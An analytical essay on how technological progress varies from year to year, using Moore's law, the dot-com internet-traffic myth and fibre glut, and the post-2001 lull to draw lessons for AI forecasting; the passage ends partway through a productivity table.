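# Uneven technological progress from year to year: the dot-com boom, the lull after 2001, the pandemic years and what they imply for AI forecasts

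## What an exponential story predicts for a single year

People often describe technology as growing exponentially, meaning that it improves by roughly the same percentage every year and will continue to. This exponential narrative began with computer chips, and engineers, investors and forecasters have since applied it to computing in general, the internet and artificial intelligence. But progress in recent decades has not felt that steady. The public took up the web quickly in the late 1990s. Internet shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and several quieter years followed. In 2020 the pandemic moved much of work, school and shopping online within weeks. Anyone who forecasts AI for the next year or two has to decide how much to infer from one fast or slow year, and that depends on what the exponential narrative implies about single years.

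### Growth rates and curves

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same factor every year. A series that starts at 1 and doubles each year runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256. It grows by 100% every year, but the last year adds 128, slightly more than the 127 added in all the earlier years combined.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If it grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. That is about 35 years at 2% growth, two years at 41% and one year at 100%. A forecast based on a wrong doubling time, like the one that circulated for internet traffic in the late 1990s, soon becomes very inaccurate because the error compounds.

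On an ordinary chart, the series above looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 128 to 256. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

Most things that grow eventually reach a ceiling. An S-curve starts out almost exponential, slows as it nears the ceiling and then flattens. Its usual formula is $K/(1+e^{-r(t-\tau)})$, where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $\tau$ the midpoint. With a ceiling of 33 and nearly the same early growth as before, the series becomes 1, 1.9, 3.7, 6.6, 11, 16.5, 22, 26.4, 29.3. It stays within 10% of the pure exponential for the first two years, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. By year eight the exponential is almost nine times as high. The S-curve's largest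 absolute gains come in years five and six, when its annual growth has already fallen from 94% in the first year to 50% and then 33%, so the years that look busiest can come well after the slowdown has begun.

Knowing that a ceiling exists is not much help if nobody can say where it is. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how Theodore Modis, a physicist who has long argued for S-curves over exponentials, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had presented the figure as notional, but it still illustrates the risk of calling a plateau early.

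### Moore's observation and Kurzweil's law

The exponential story began with a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, in which Gordon Moore (1965) noted that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected that rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the doubling had held. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for 32, and cleverer devices and layouts for the remaining 100 or so. Since better devices and layouts could add only perhaps another factor of four, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this slower rate, which lasted. *Neuromorphic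 engineering*, an article on brain-inspired computing, gives 2,300 transistors (the switches that make up a chip) for an early microprocessor and 200 billion for a modern graphics processor, or about 26 doublings in a little over fifty years.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the observation into a general law. He accepts that any single method follows an S-curve, but argues that another takes over when it reaches its limits, so that the successive S-curves form a continuing exponential. He counts Moore's law as the fifth such method in computing, and expected it to end by 2019 while computing kept improving. He also claims that the growth rate itself has risen, with computer speed per dollar doubling every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential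 trends in information technology* quotes him extending the claim to "every aspect of information and information technology".

The idea has appeal beyond chips. Fisher and Severini trace it back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal extraction in 1904, and forward to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, observes that each boom since has had its own exponential chart.

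Kurzweil calls these trends "smooth and predictable", but there is some reason to doubt "smooth". At Transcendent Man Live, a public conversation with him, the audience saw a chart of computing power per dollar since 1890 and heard that two world wars, the Depression and the latest recession had not disrupted the trend. Each step up the vertical scale was a factor of 100,000. If a quantity that normally doubles every two years stands still for three, it falls behind its trend by a factor of 2.8, which is less than a tenth of one step on that chart. A century-long logarithmic chart is therefore good evidence about the average growth rate but nearly useless for single years.

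### What is supposed to be growing

"Progress" can refer to at least five quantities. Best performance, or the frontier, is the highest level anyone has reached on a named measure. Price is what a fixed amount of performance costs. Use is how many people or firms have adopted the technology and how heavily they rely on it. Investment is the money and equipment going into the technology. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, usually for a whole economy.

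Measures of technological change can grow at very different rates in the same years. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, was updated in November 2026 and puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. The cost of training a leading model has meanwhile risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price of using AI for a given quantity of text, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. US labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, doubling about every 33 years.

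Even measures that sound alike can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Transistors per square millimetre doubled more slowly, every 17 months and later every 33, because part of the increase per chip came from making chips bigger. A claim that "chips doubled every two years" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what doubled.

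Labour productivity is the measure furthest from the technology itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) divides an index of real output by an index of hours worked, and lists influences on the ratio besides technology, including capital investment, how fully firms use their capacity, the organisation of work and managerial skill. The quarterly figures therefore vary widely. In the business sector, the annualised growth rate was −1.0% in the first quarter of 2025, 5.2% in the third and 0.6% at the start of 2026. The bureau also revises the figures after publication. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), it raised its second-quarter figure for non-farm business from 1.4% to 2.1% when it published the third. One quarter of this series is not good evidence of a technological surge or stall, and a single year is not much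 better.

A sixth meaning is visible change, the new products and abilities that ordinary people notice. Most people have this meaning in mind, but hardly anyone measures it, and it can differ from all the others. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everybody noticed. The growth rate was the same, but the later increase was 60 million machines rather than 60,000. A year full of visible change is therefore weak evidence that anything sped up, and a year without it need not be a lull, meaning a period in which some stated measure grows much more slowly than its long-run average.

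### Level shift, trend change and pull-forward

If a measure really does jump, its later growth depends on the kind of jump. In a level shift, the measure rises once and then resumes its old growth rate from the higher level. In a trend change, the growth rate moves to a new value and stays there. In a pull-forward, growth that would have come anyway arrives early, and slow years follow until the measure returns to its old trend.

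The three cases below use invented figures. The trend is 10% growth a year, which would give 100, 110, 121, 133, 146, 161, 177. In each case, growth in year 2 is 30% instead.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 143 | 157 | 173 | 190 | 209 |
| Trend change | 100 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 242 | 314 | 408 |
| Pull-forward | 100 | 110 | 143 | 145 | 146 | 161 | 177 |

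At the end of year 2 the three rows are identical, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the measure's past values alone. A forecaster who mistakes a pull-forward for a trend change will predict 2.3 times the actual value for year 6. One more year of data helps, though in a noisy series it may take two or three to tell 10% growth from 1%. In the pull-forward row, growth nearly stops in years 3 and 4, but this lull means very little because the measure is exactly on the old trend by year 4.

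For the first two cases, statisticians have a standard method: they fit a line to the data before an event, then estimate separately how far the level jumped and how much the slope changed. *Effects of the expansion of integrated maternal-fetal intensive care centers*, a study of newborns in Korea, applies this method to a health policy. A pull-forward is harder to identify because it looks like a jump in level until the offsetting slowdown begins.

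AI offers a likely trend change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model, and its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. For models without that ability the rate was 6 points a year. Two years at the new rate is already long for a one-off jump. (The index rises in a straight line, so anyone who wants to call it exponential must first say what a point is worth.)

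### A steady average made of unequal years

The weak form of the exponential narrative is that a measure's average growth rate stays roughly constant over a decade, while the strong form is that the measure grows by a similar percentage every year. People often switch between the two, usually by citing evidence for the weak form and then using the strong form to forecast the next year.

Computer chips, the standard example of exponential progress, show how much growth in a single year can differ from the long-run rate. Burg and Ausubel took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves of growth. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. If each wave is treated as a tenfold rise over nine years, density grows by an average of 29% a year and doubles every 33 months, which matches the rate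 they get by fitting a single exponential to the data from 1973 on. In this simplified cycle, growth is about 47% in each of the six good years and near zero in the other three, so a forecaster who knew the long-run rate perfectly and predicted 29% for next year would always be wrong.

The unevenness looks solid, but the exact count of six waves doesn't. Burg and Ausubel looked for steep stretches followed by flat ones and gave preference to steady states, and an annual series from essentially two companies is little data for a model with that many parts. On their statistical criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the waves score much better than a steady exponential, but six waves score only modestly better than two.

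Epoch AI notes that the 49% annual gain in AI chips' performance per dollar came "in spurts". Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips are not unusual in this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies and concluded that long-term trends tend to be consistent even though single years vary. Their figures for memory chips imply that costs fall by an average of 36% a year, but vary randomly enough around that trend that they would not fall at all in roughly one year in eight.

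One flat year, if measured accurately, counts against the strong form of the exponential story. By that standard, the strong form has already failed for transistor density, and it was never very plausible for technologies that arrive in product generations. The weak form is consistent with one flat year, and even with three in a row if earlier cycles included pauses that long.

The weak form has sometimes failed. Someone who in 1975 projected another decade of annual doubling would have expected a 1,024-fold increase by 1985, whereas Moore's revised rate gives 32-fold. The average had held for a decade and then changed, which is evidence against it. The weak form also fails for many technologies, so there is no general rate of improvement to assume for a new invention. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement.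 Coal has had no long-term price trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity became more expensive.

A believer can avoid all of this by changing the measure. If transistor counts stall, they can switch to speed per dollar, and if that stalls, Kurzweil's chain of S-curves allows for a pause before the next method takes over. He may well be right about the chain, but a claim compatible with any plateau predicts nothing about a particular one. A fair test fixes the measure, the expected rate and the period before looking at the data. For AI, the data don't yet cover a long enough period. Epoch AI's series for training compute starts in 2020 and the one for chip price-performance in 2023, so neither spans the decade needed to test the weak form.

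## The dot-com boom, 1995 to 2000

Unlike AI, internet traffic has a ten-year record, so we can use it to test both forms of the exponential narrative. It also shows how badly an industry can misjudge its own growth rate. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* endorsed a claim already circulating among network companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow by a factor of $2^{3.65}$, or about 12.6, every year. In the same month Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T finished a study that put the real factor at about 2.

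### What the traffic did

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the main US backbone, the long-distance part of the internet, and good traffic statistics were public. Commercial carriers then took over and mostly kept their figures private, so Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, had to estimate traffic for December 1997 indirectly. They calculated that about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading at 5,000 bits per second, would generate some 1,000 terabytes a month, and they expected offices to generate at least as much. The public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to each other, handled about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30% of the total, which gave 4,000 terabytes. MCI, a large carrier, had announced its weekly volume, and its probable market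 share implied a total between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes a month.

These figures are rough and don't fully match later ones. In 1998 the pair put mid-1996 traffic at 1,800 terabytes a month, yet their 2001 estimate for December 1996 is only 1,500. But if traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1,500, it would have reached nearly 19,000 by December 1997, and none of their methods gives anything close to that.

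*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) later covered the whole decade. The multiples in the last column use the midpoint of each range.

| December | US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92 (over two years) |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2 |
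| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1 |

The 100-day figure was close to the truth for 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled about every 112 days. That burst supplied 6.5 of the decade's 15 or so doublings and left traffic at about 23 times its old trend by December 1996. Traffic then went back to doubling once a year. Much of the industry mistook this one-time jump for a lasting change in the growth rate.

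The long-run average would also have misled a forecaster. Traffic grew 2.8-fold a year on average over the full decade, but growth was well below that in eight of the ten years.

Whether there was a burst also depends on the measure. The Commerce Department's own table shows that the number of computers connected to the internet grew by 81%, 107%, 94% and 52% in the four years to July 1997, without a sudden surge. Traffic per machine did jump, which Coffman and Odlyzko attribute to the arrival of millions of new users and to web browsers, which brought pages full of pictures. But traffic didn't jump everywhere. On SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, it grew about 2.5-fold a year through the 1990s, and the web made no visible difference to the rate.

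Growth after 1996 is less certain than the table suggests, because "doubling" here covers anything from 70% to 150% a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko mentions that the consulting firm RHK estimated 200%. J. P. Morgan and McKinsey estimated about 100%, but they relied partly on his and Coffman's work, so their estimate isn't an independent check. Still, people who had looked at data disagreed over whether traffic was doubling or tripling each year, and none of them defended a factor of 12.6.

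Odlyzko also showed that simple arithmetic could have ruled out the popular figure. Traffic that doubled every three months from the end of 1994 would have grown almost 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Divided among 500 million users, that traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. But most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

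### How the wrong number spread

The figure came from UUNet, the internet arm of the telephone company WorldCom. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article, traces its first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a company promoting software that eased the load on networks. The paper quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, and its data ended in 1996, the last year of the burst. The Commerce Department cited Inktomi, and the Associated Press then reported the figure as a government finding. A month later, Curt (1998) observed in *INTERNET INFO FOR REAL PEOPLE*, a local newspaper column, that this one line had stuck. By then traffic had been growing at the slower rate for more than a year.

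UUNet's executives may have been talking about capacity rather than traffic. Odlyzko (2010), in *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, concludes that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore mostly meant the capacity of UUNet's own network. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. WorldCom later gave the same explanation, but it doesn't account for a statement from September 2000, when UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

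In 2010 Odlyzko asked engineers whether they had believed the claim about Internet traffic growth during the boom, and published the answers as *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Those who had joined the industry late or worked for small providers tended to take the claim seriously, because their own traffic was growing very fast (one remembered 1,000-fold growth in two years). Veterans at large carriers were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because it helped them win budgets. The engineers were recalling events from a decade earlier and writing to a man already known for attacking the claim, so their answers probably overstate how many people recognized that it was false.

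Odlyzko's own experience at AT&T fits them, though. At the end of 2000, the managers of its internet service were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He persuaded the managers that it was only doubling, and many seemed disappointed. But AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the correction meant that the company was gaining market share, not losing it.

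Network construction also contributed to the confusion. Shortages of equipment and lines caused part of the slowdown in traffic growth in 1997, and carriers then added capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998. To anyone watching the construction, this would have looked like the earlier traffic boom. Annual traffic growth stayed at about 100% even after the capacity was added, though in 1997 someone who expected faster growth could reasonably have argued that the shortages were holding back demand.

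### From a growth rate to a glut of fibre

To decide how much fibre to order, planners had to forecast all traffic on the long-distance network, including the internet's share. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, identifies two mistakes in these forecasts: planners assumed an absurd growth rate for internet traffic, and then applied it to the rest of the network's traffic.

At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of US long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private business lines and similar data services used 45% and were growing by 40%. Voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. If each part keeps its growth rate for four years, total demand rises by a factor of

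$$0.10 \times 2^4 + 0.45 \times 1.4^4 + 0.45 \times 1.1^4 \approx 4.0,$$

which matches Odlyzko's estimate of what actually happened by the end of 2001. Applying the internet's true rate to the whole network gives 16. Using the 100-day rate for the internet alone gives about 2,500, and using it for the whole network gives almost 25,000.

Companies and analysts presented numbers like these to investors. After the third quarter of 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand in the next few years. Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, had compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. New capacity did not always fill so readily. In May 1998 JANET, the UK's academic network, doubled its capacity across the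 Atlantic and announced that users were filling the new link briskly, but its daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third.

More than a dozen companies built national or international networks, and between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 they increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold. Over the same period, engineers increased the capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold with wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one strand. The first such systems had reached the market in 1996, according to a history from Optica, the optics society. The extra fibre and the new equipment together increased capacity roughly 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. Either alone would have met that demand. In 2002 only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use.

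TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that $150 billion was wasted in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. It is harder to judge how much of that to blame on one bad statistic. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which made all forecasts of the market very uncertain. Money was also easy to raise, and an industry official quoted by the Richmond Fed remembered the cheap capital and the growth statistics together. The false growth rate was probably less an independent cause than the standard answer to anyone who asked whether the world needed another network. Without it, many of these projects would have been much harder to justify.

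Odlyzko (2023) reports in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, correctly planned on traffic doubling each year. He learned this when he advised on lawsuits after the crash. The correct forecast did not protect the company, because it had also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain ships, permits and undersea fibre. The rivals obtained them, and many entered the market because they believed traffic was growing ten times as fast.

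### "Internet time"

Belief in explosive traffic growth went along with a broader belief in "internet time", the idea that everything happened faster online and one year on the web was equivalent to several ordinary ones. In the same mailing-list discussion as Odlyzko's, Perry (2010) points to the phrase "Internet Time x4" in a newsletter from LINX, the London exchange where networks swap traffic. LINX's traffic had once grown 5.5-fold in a year, so the idea must have looked like plain observation to people there. For investors, it implied that the first company into a market might never be caught, and that being first was worth almost any price.

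The best-known evidence for internet time was a comparison of how long different technologies took to reach 50 million users. The Commerce Department gave 38 years for radio, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for television and four for the internet. Most of the numbers came from Mary Meeker and Sharon Pearson, analysts at Morgan Stanley. According to The Star, Meeker's growth charts could move markets.

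These figures are not directly comparable. The television figure covers American users, while those for computers and the internet cover the world. Radio's 38 years also include a long period before the public had much to listen to, whereas the internet's four begin in 1993, when an easy graphical browser appeared. The internet took six years if counted from 1991, when the National Science Foundation lifted its limits on commercial use, and eight if counted from the first experimental use of the web in 1989. That is still fast, but it no longer suggests that a year online brought as much change as three or four years elsewhere.

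Odlyzko thought the web and its browsers were an exception even among internet technologies. He wrote that other new products and services, including basic engineering such as IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, still took about a decade to reach most of their potential users. If he was right, people who believed in internet time were generalising from one recent success.

Dave Karpf, a later critic of internet time, is more interested in the belief's effects. In unsigned replies beneath his post on the subject, apparently written by him, he argues that investors' faith in constant acceleration guides where they put their money, and so affects which companies and products get built. He also sees a political use for the belief: if technology always moves too fast for governments, they may as well leave it to investors and founders. This claim about motives is hard to test,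 but the fibre boom is a fair example of investment driven by a belief about speed.

### Forecasts from the boom

The Commerce Department's 1998 report collected many forecasts that analysts and technologists had made for specific dates. The forecasts below, with two from the telecommunications industry, have reasonably clear outcomes.

| Forecast | Outcome | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people online by 2000 | About 304 million | Date, and size by a factor of three |
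| A billion people online by 2005 | About a billion | Nothing much |
| Several hundred satellites bringing fast internet to the whole planet by 2002 | No such network in 2002; comparable services arrived around 2020 | Date, by nearly two decades |
| The most optimistic 1998 projections for online commerce | Exceeded within a year | Size: too cautious |
| US data traffic overtaking voice around 2002 (Coffman and Odlyzko) | On course at the end of 2000 | Nothing much |
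| A shortage of fibre in the years after 2000 (Crowe) | A large surplus | Direction |

Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, was among those who expected a billion users as early as 2000. The Commerce Department doubted this because much of the developing world lacked basic telephone networks, but it thought the number could reach a billion in 2005. The department's later report, *Digital Economy 2000* (2000), gives a figure of 304 million users, almost 80% more than a year earlier. Reaching a billion in 2005 then required growth of only 27% a year, so the department's forecast, the better of the two, allowed for growth to slow sharply.

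By contrast, the department's 1999 follow-up found electronic commerce ahead of the previous year's highest projections, according to the Scout Report, a guide to online resources. That finding relied on private estimates, since the first official count of online retail sales did not appear until March 2000. It showed $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999, only 0.64% of all retail sales.

Forecasts of online trade between businesses are nearly impossible to score. One research firm expected this trade to reach $327 billion in 2002, and another expected $208.5 billion. But firms had been trading electronically over private networks for years, and estimates of that trade also varied. One put it at $162 billion worldwide in 1997, while another put it at $500 billion in the United States alone in 1996. The lower figure counted only transactions completed electronically from order to payment.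 The same forecast for 2002 could be right or wrong depending on which definition the scorer used.

Coffman and Odlyzko's forecast did well because they found the current growth rate. At the end of 2000, US voice traffic was 53,000 terabytes a month and internet traffic was 20,000 to 35,000. If internet traffic kept doubling every year while voice grew by 8% a year, internet traffic would overtake voice between September 2001 and the summer of 2002. Crowe's forecast, which assumed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, was the only one of the six to get the direction wrong.

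These six forecasts suggest that people who foresaw what the internet would be used for could still be wrong by years about when. There are only six, and they happen to be easy to check, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate for the period.

### What users gained and what investors paid

The growth in internet use was real, from fewer than 5 million Americans in 1993 to around 150 million by the end of 2000. Estimates for 1997 run from 46 million to 62 million. Computing power also became cheaper. By Intel's figures, the price of a given amount of processing power halved each year on average between 1991 and 1997. The price fell unevenly, by about 40% a year up to 1994 and then by 68% in 1995.

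Even accurate traffic figures would have been a poor guide to how much money companies would make. In 2000 American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of what the internet carried. Yet mobile companies took in about $49 billion, while Coffman and Odlyzko put the revenue from internet connections at under $25 billion. Customers paid far more per byte for mobile calls than for internet access.

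Share prices rose with the excitement. The Nasdaq Composite, the share index with the most technology companies, began 1995 at about 750. It had risen almost sevenfold by 10 March 2000, when it peaked at 5,048.62, according to EconPort. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a financial bubble, in which buyers push prices far above what assets are worth, from overbuilding in the real economy, and notes that the two usually go together, using the dot-com boom as an example. By December 2025, the AI boom had lifted one standard measure of US share prices relative to earnings close to its dot-com peak.

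## The quiet years after the crash, 2001 to 2006

The Nasdaq fell 77% from its March 2000 peak to 1,185 on 23 September 2002 and did not close above that peak until 2015. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) put the lost market value at $4.4 trillion, including $1 trillion in Silicon Valley's 150 largest companies.

Some people concluded that the internet had stopped growing. *PIP Data on Home Broadband Growth*, a blog post from June 2003, mentions frequent conversations with people who believed that every internet growth statistic they had ever heard had gone into reverse, as investment in fact had.

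### What investors stopped paying for

Funding for internet companies took more than a year to dry up. In the second and third quarters of 2000, 27 venture-backed internet firms went public, and venture capitalists raised another $16.5 billion. Internet firms had made 44 initial public offerings in the third quarter of 1999, but they made none in the last quarter of 2000. By the third quarter of 2001, according to Goldfarb and colleagues, new commitments to internet-related venture funds had fallen to $283 million, about 2 percent of their level at the end of 1999. Venture capitalists backed 490 internet firms in the first quarter of 2000 but only about 50 a quarter by mid-2002, roughly the same as in early 1998.

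Telecoms companies fell further because they had borrowed so much. Chi Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, was an engineer at a company that made boxes for increasing network capacity. She recalls in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* that the company often lent customers the money to buy the boxes. This "vendor financing" worked until lending stopped, when suppliers lost both new orders and the repayments on old ones. Her employer went under, WorldCom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, and the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their share value. American carriers cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

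### What users went on doing

The Nasdaq figures below are year-end closes. The sales figures are sums of the quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*. The data on home broadband come from Pew Research Center (2013), the data on internet use from a longer Pew series, and the data on productivity from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
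|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 2,471 | 1,950 | 1,336 | 2,003 | 2,175 | 2,205 | 2,415 |
| US online retail sales, $ billion | 27.2 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 88.8 | 109.8 |
| Growth in online sales | – | 23% | 30% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| US adults with home broadband | 3% | 6% | 11% | 16% | 24% | 30% or 33% | 42% |
| US adults using the internet | 52% | 55% | 59% | 61% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
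| Growth in US labour productivity | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Annual online sales had no lull in these years. They grew by 23% to 30% every year, which is about as close as real data get to the strong form of the exponential narrative. The quarterly figures are less smooth. In the last quarter of 2000, sales were 70% higher than a year before. By the third quarter of 2001, during a recession and with the September 11 attacks near the quarter's end, that rate had dropped to 11%, which gave good reason to think that online shopping was stalling. Growth picked up again within months, and by the third quarter of 2002 the rate was 38%. Sales did stall later, growing by only 4% in 2008 and 3% in 2009.

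Few people would have noticed this growth in their daily lives. Online shops' share of retail spending tripled between early 2000 and late 2005, but only from 0.8% to 2.6%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*.

Home broadband use grew fourteenfold in six years. *Home Broadband Adoption 2006* (Horrigan, 2006) reports that the number of users grew by 50%, 67%, 20% and 40% in the four years from March 2002. The apparent lull in the year to March 2005 depends on a single survey result. Horrigan puts the share of adults with home broadband in March 2005 at 30%, while Pew's later series puts it at 33%. With the 33% figure, the share grew by 38% in the year to March 2005 and 27% in the next, making the second year the slower of the two.

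Pew's analysts twice expected a slowdown. In 2003, after a year of 50% growth, Pew Research Center's *Broadband Adoption at Home* predicted that the "torrid growth pace will likely slow", because fewer experienced dial-up users wanted to upgrade. Growth instead rose to 67%. A later Pew report made a similar forecast on the grounds that the keenest users had already switched, and the trade site ClickZ covered it under the headline *Broadband Adoption Reaches Plateau*. Horrigan then reported 40% growth for the year to March 2006. Both forecasts were sensible, but they treated demand as fixed. Between early 2004 and late 2005, the average monthly bill for broadband over a telephone line fell from $38 to $32, and adoption grew fastest in middle-income households.

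Growth in the share of adults using the internet slowed after the rush of newcomers in the 1990s, to only two percentage points a year in 2003 and 2004. With survey errors of a point or two, neither year means much alone. But people already online were getting faster connections. Horrigan attributes about three-quarters of the broadband growth in 2005–06 to existing users who gave up dial-up. Among home broadband users, 42% had posted something of their own online, compared with 27% of dial-up users. Keen users may have bought broadband first, but either way the audience and contributors for later social media were forming during these years.

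The common memory of these years as quiet is accurate for share prices, venture funding and telecoms investment, and partly accurate for new internet users. It is wrong for online shopping and broadband, and for labour productivity, which grew faster in 2002 than in any year of the boom.

### How many dot-coms failed

People typically guess that 90% of dot-coms failed, according to VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business*. The best-remembered firms, such as the grocery service Webvan, are a poor sample because their expensive failures made them famous. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller found a better sample in the files of one venture capital fund in the American Northeast.

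The sample began with 1,142 requests for funding. Limiting it to firms that planned to earn revenue online and had built a working website with something to sell left 788. Of these, 48% survived to 2004, meaning that the firm, or a company that had bought it, still offered the same service.

The definition of survival is fairly generous, but the popular guess is still wrong under a stricter one. Counting the 205 internet ventures that never launched as failures lowers the survival rate to about 38%, and counting the 57 acquired survivors as failures too lowers it to 32%. Other choices made the measured rate lower. The sample probably contained too many weak startups, and the researchers counted a company as dead if its website was abandoned, even if the site still loaded. Only 14% of the firms in the sample ever received venture capital, although VentureBeat describes them as firms that received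 it in 1999.

The yearly losses don't look unusually high for a new industry either. On average, about 14% of the firms closed each year, compared with 15% for both American car makers in the 1900s and television manufacturers in the early 1950s. Closures jumped in 2000, but the worst year in the sample was 2004, when 19% shut down. New manufacturing plants in established industries did better, with about two-thirds lasting five years.

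Many of the firms survived, but investors still did badly. Of the 788 firms, 138 had raised at least $3 million each, and $2.92 billion in total. Half of the 138 closed, and 17 sold themselves or otherwise paid out to investors. The combined annual return on the firms that closed or paid out was −44.5%, even on generous assumptions about the sales. Raising more money did not help a firm survive. Goldfarb and colleagues blame a strategy called "Get Big Fast", in which startups spent heavily to claim a market before anyone else could. Webvan followed this strategy and collapsed. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, which stayed in New York and slowly worked out how to deliver groceries at lower cost.

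Kirsch suggested in a 2006 announcement from the Robert H. Smith School of Business that there may have been too few dot-coms. On this view, founders stayed out of markets because they believed the first well-funded entrant had already won. The 48% survival rate fits that idea, but it could also be high because small websites cost very little to keep running. It is therefore much weaker evidence about how many internet businesses there should have been than about what happened to them.

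### Productivity grew fast, then slowed

Labour productivity growth sped up after 2000, when many economists expected it to slow. Computers had driven the acceleration of the late 1990s, and firms were now buying far fewer of them. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) used growth accounting to explain the speed-up. This method separates the growth in output per hour that comes from more equipment per worker and a more skilled workforce from a remainder called multifactor productivity, which covers better technology and organisation along with anything unmeasured. The figures below regroup their results and are in percentage points a year.

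| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using information technology | 0.74 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
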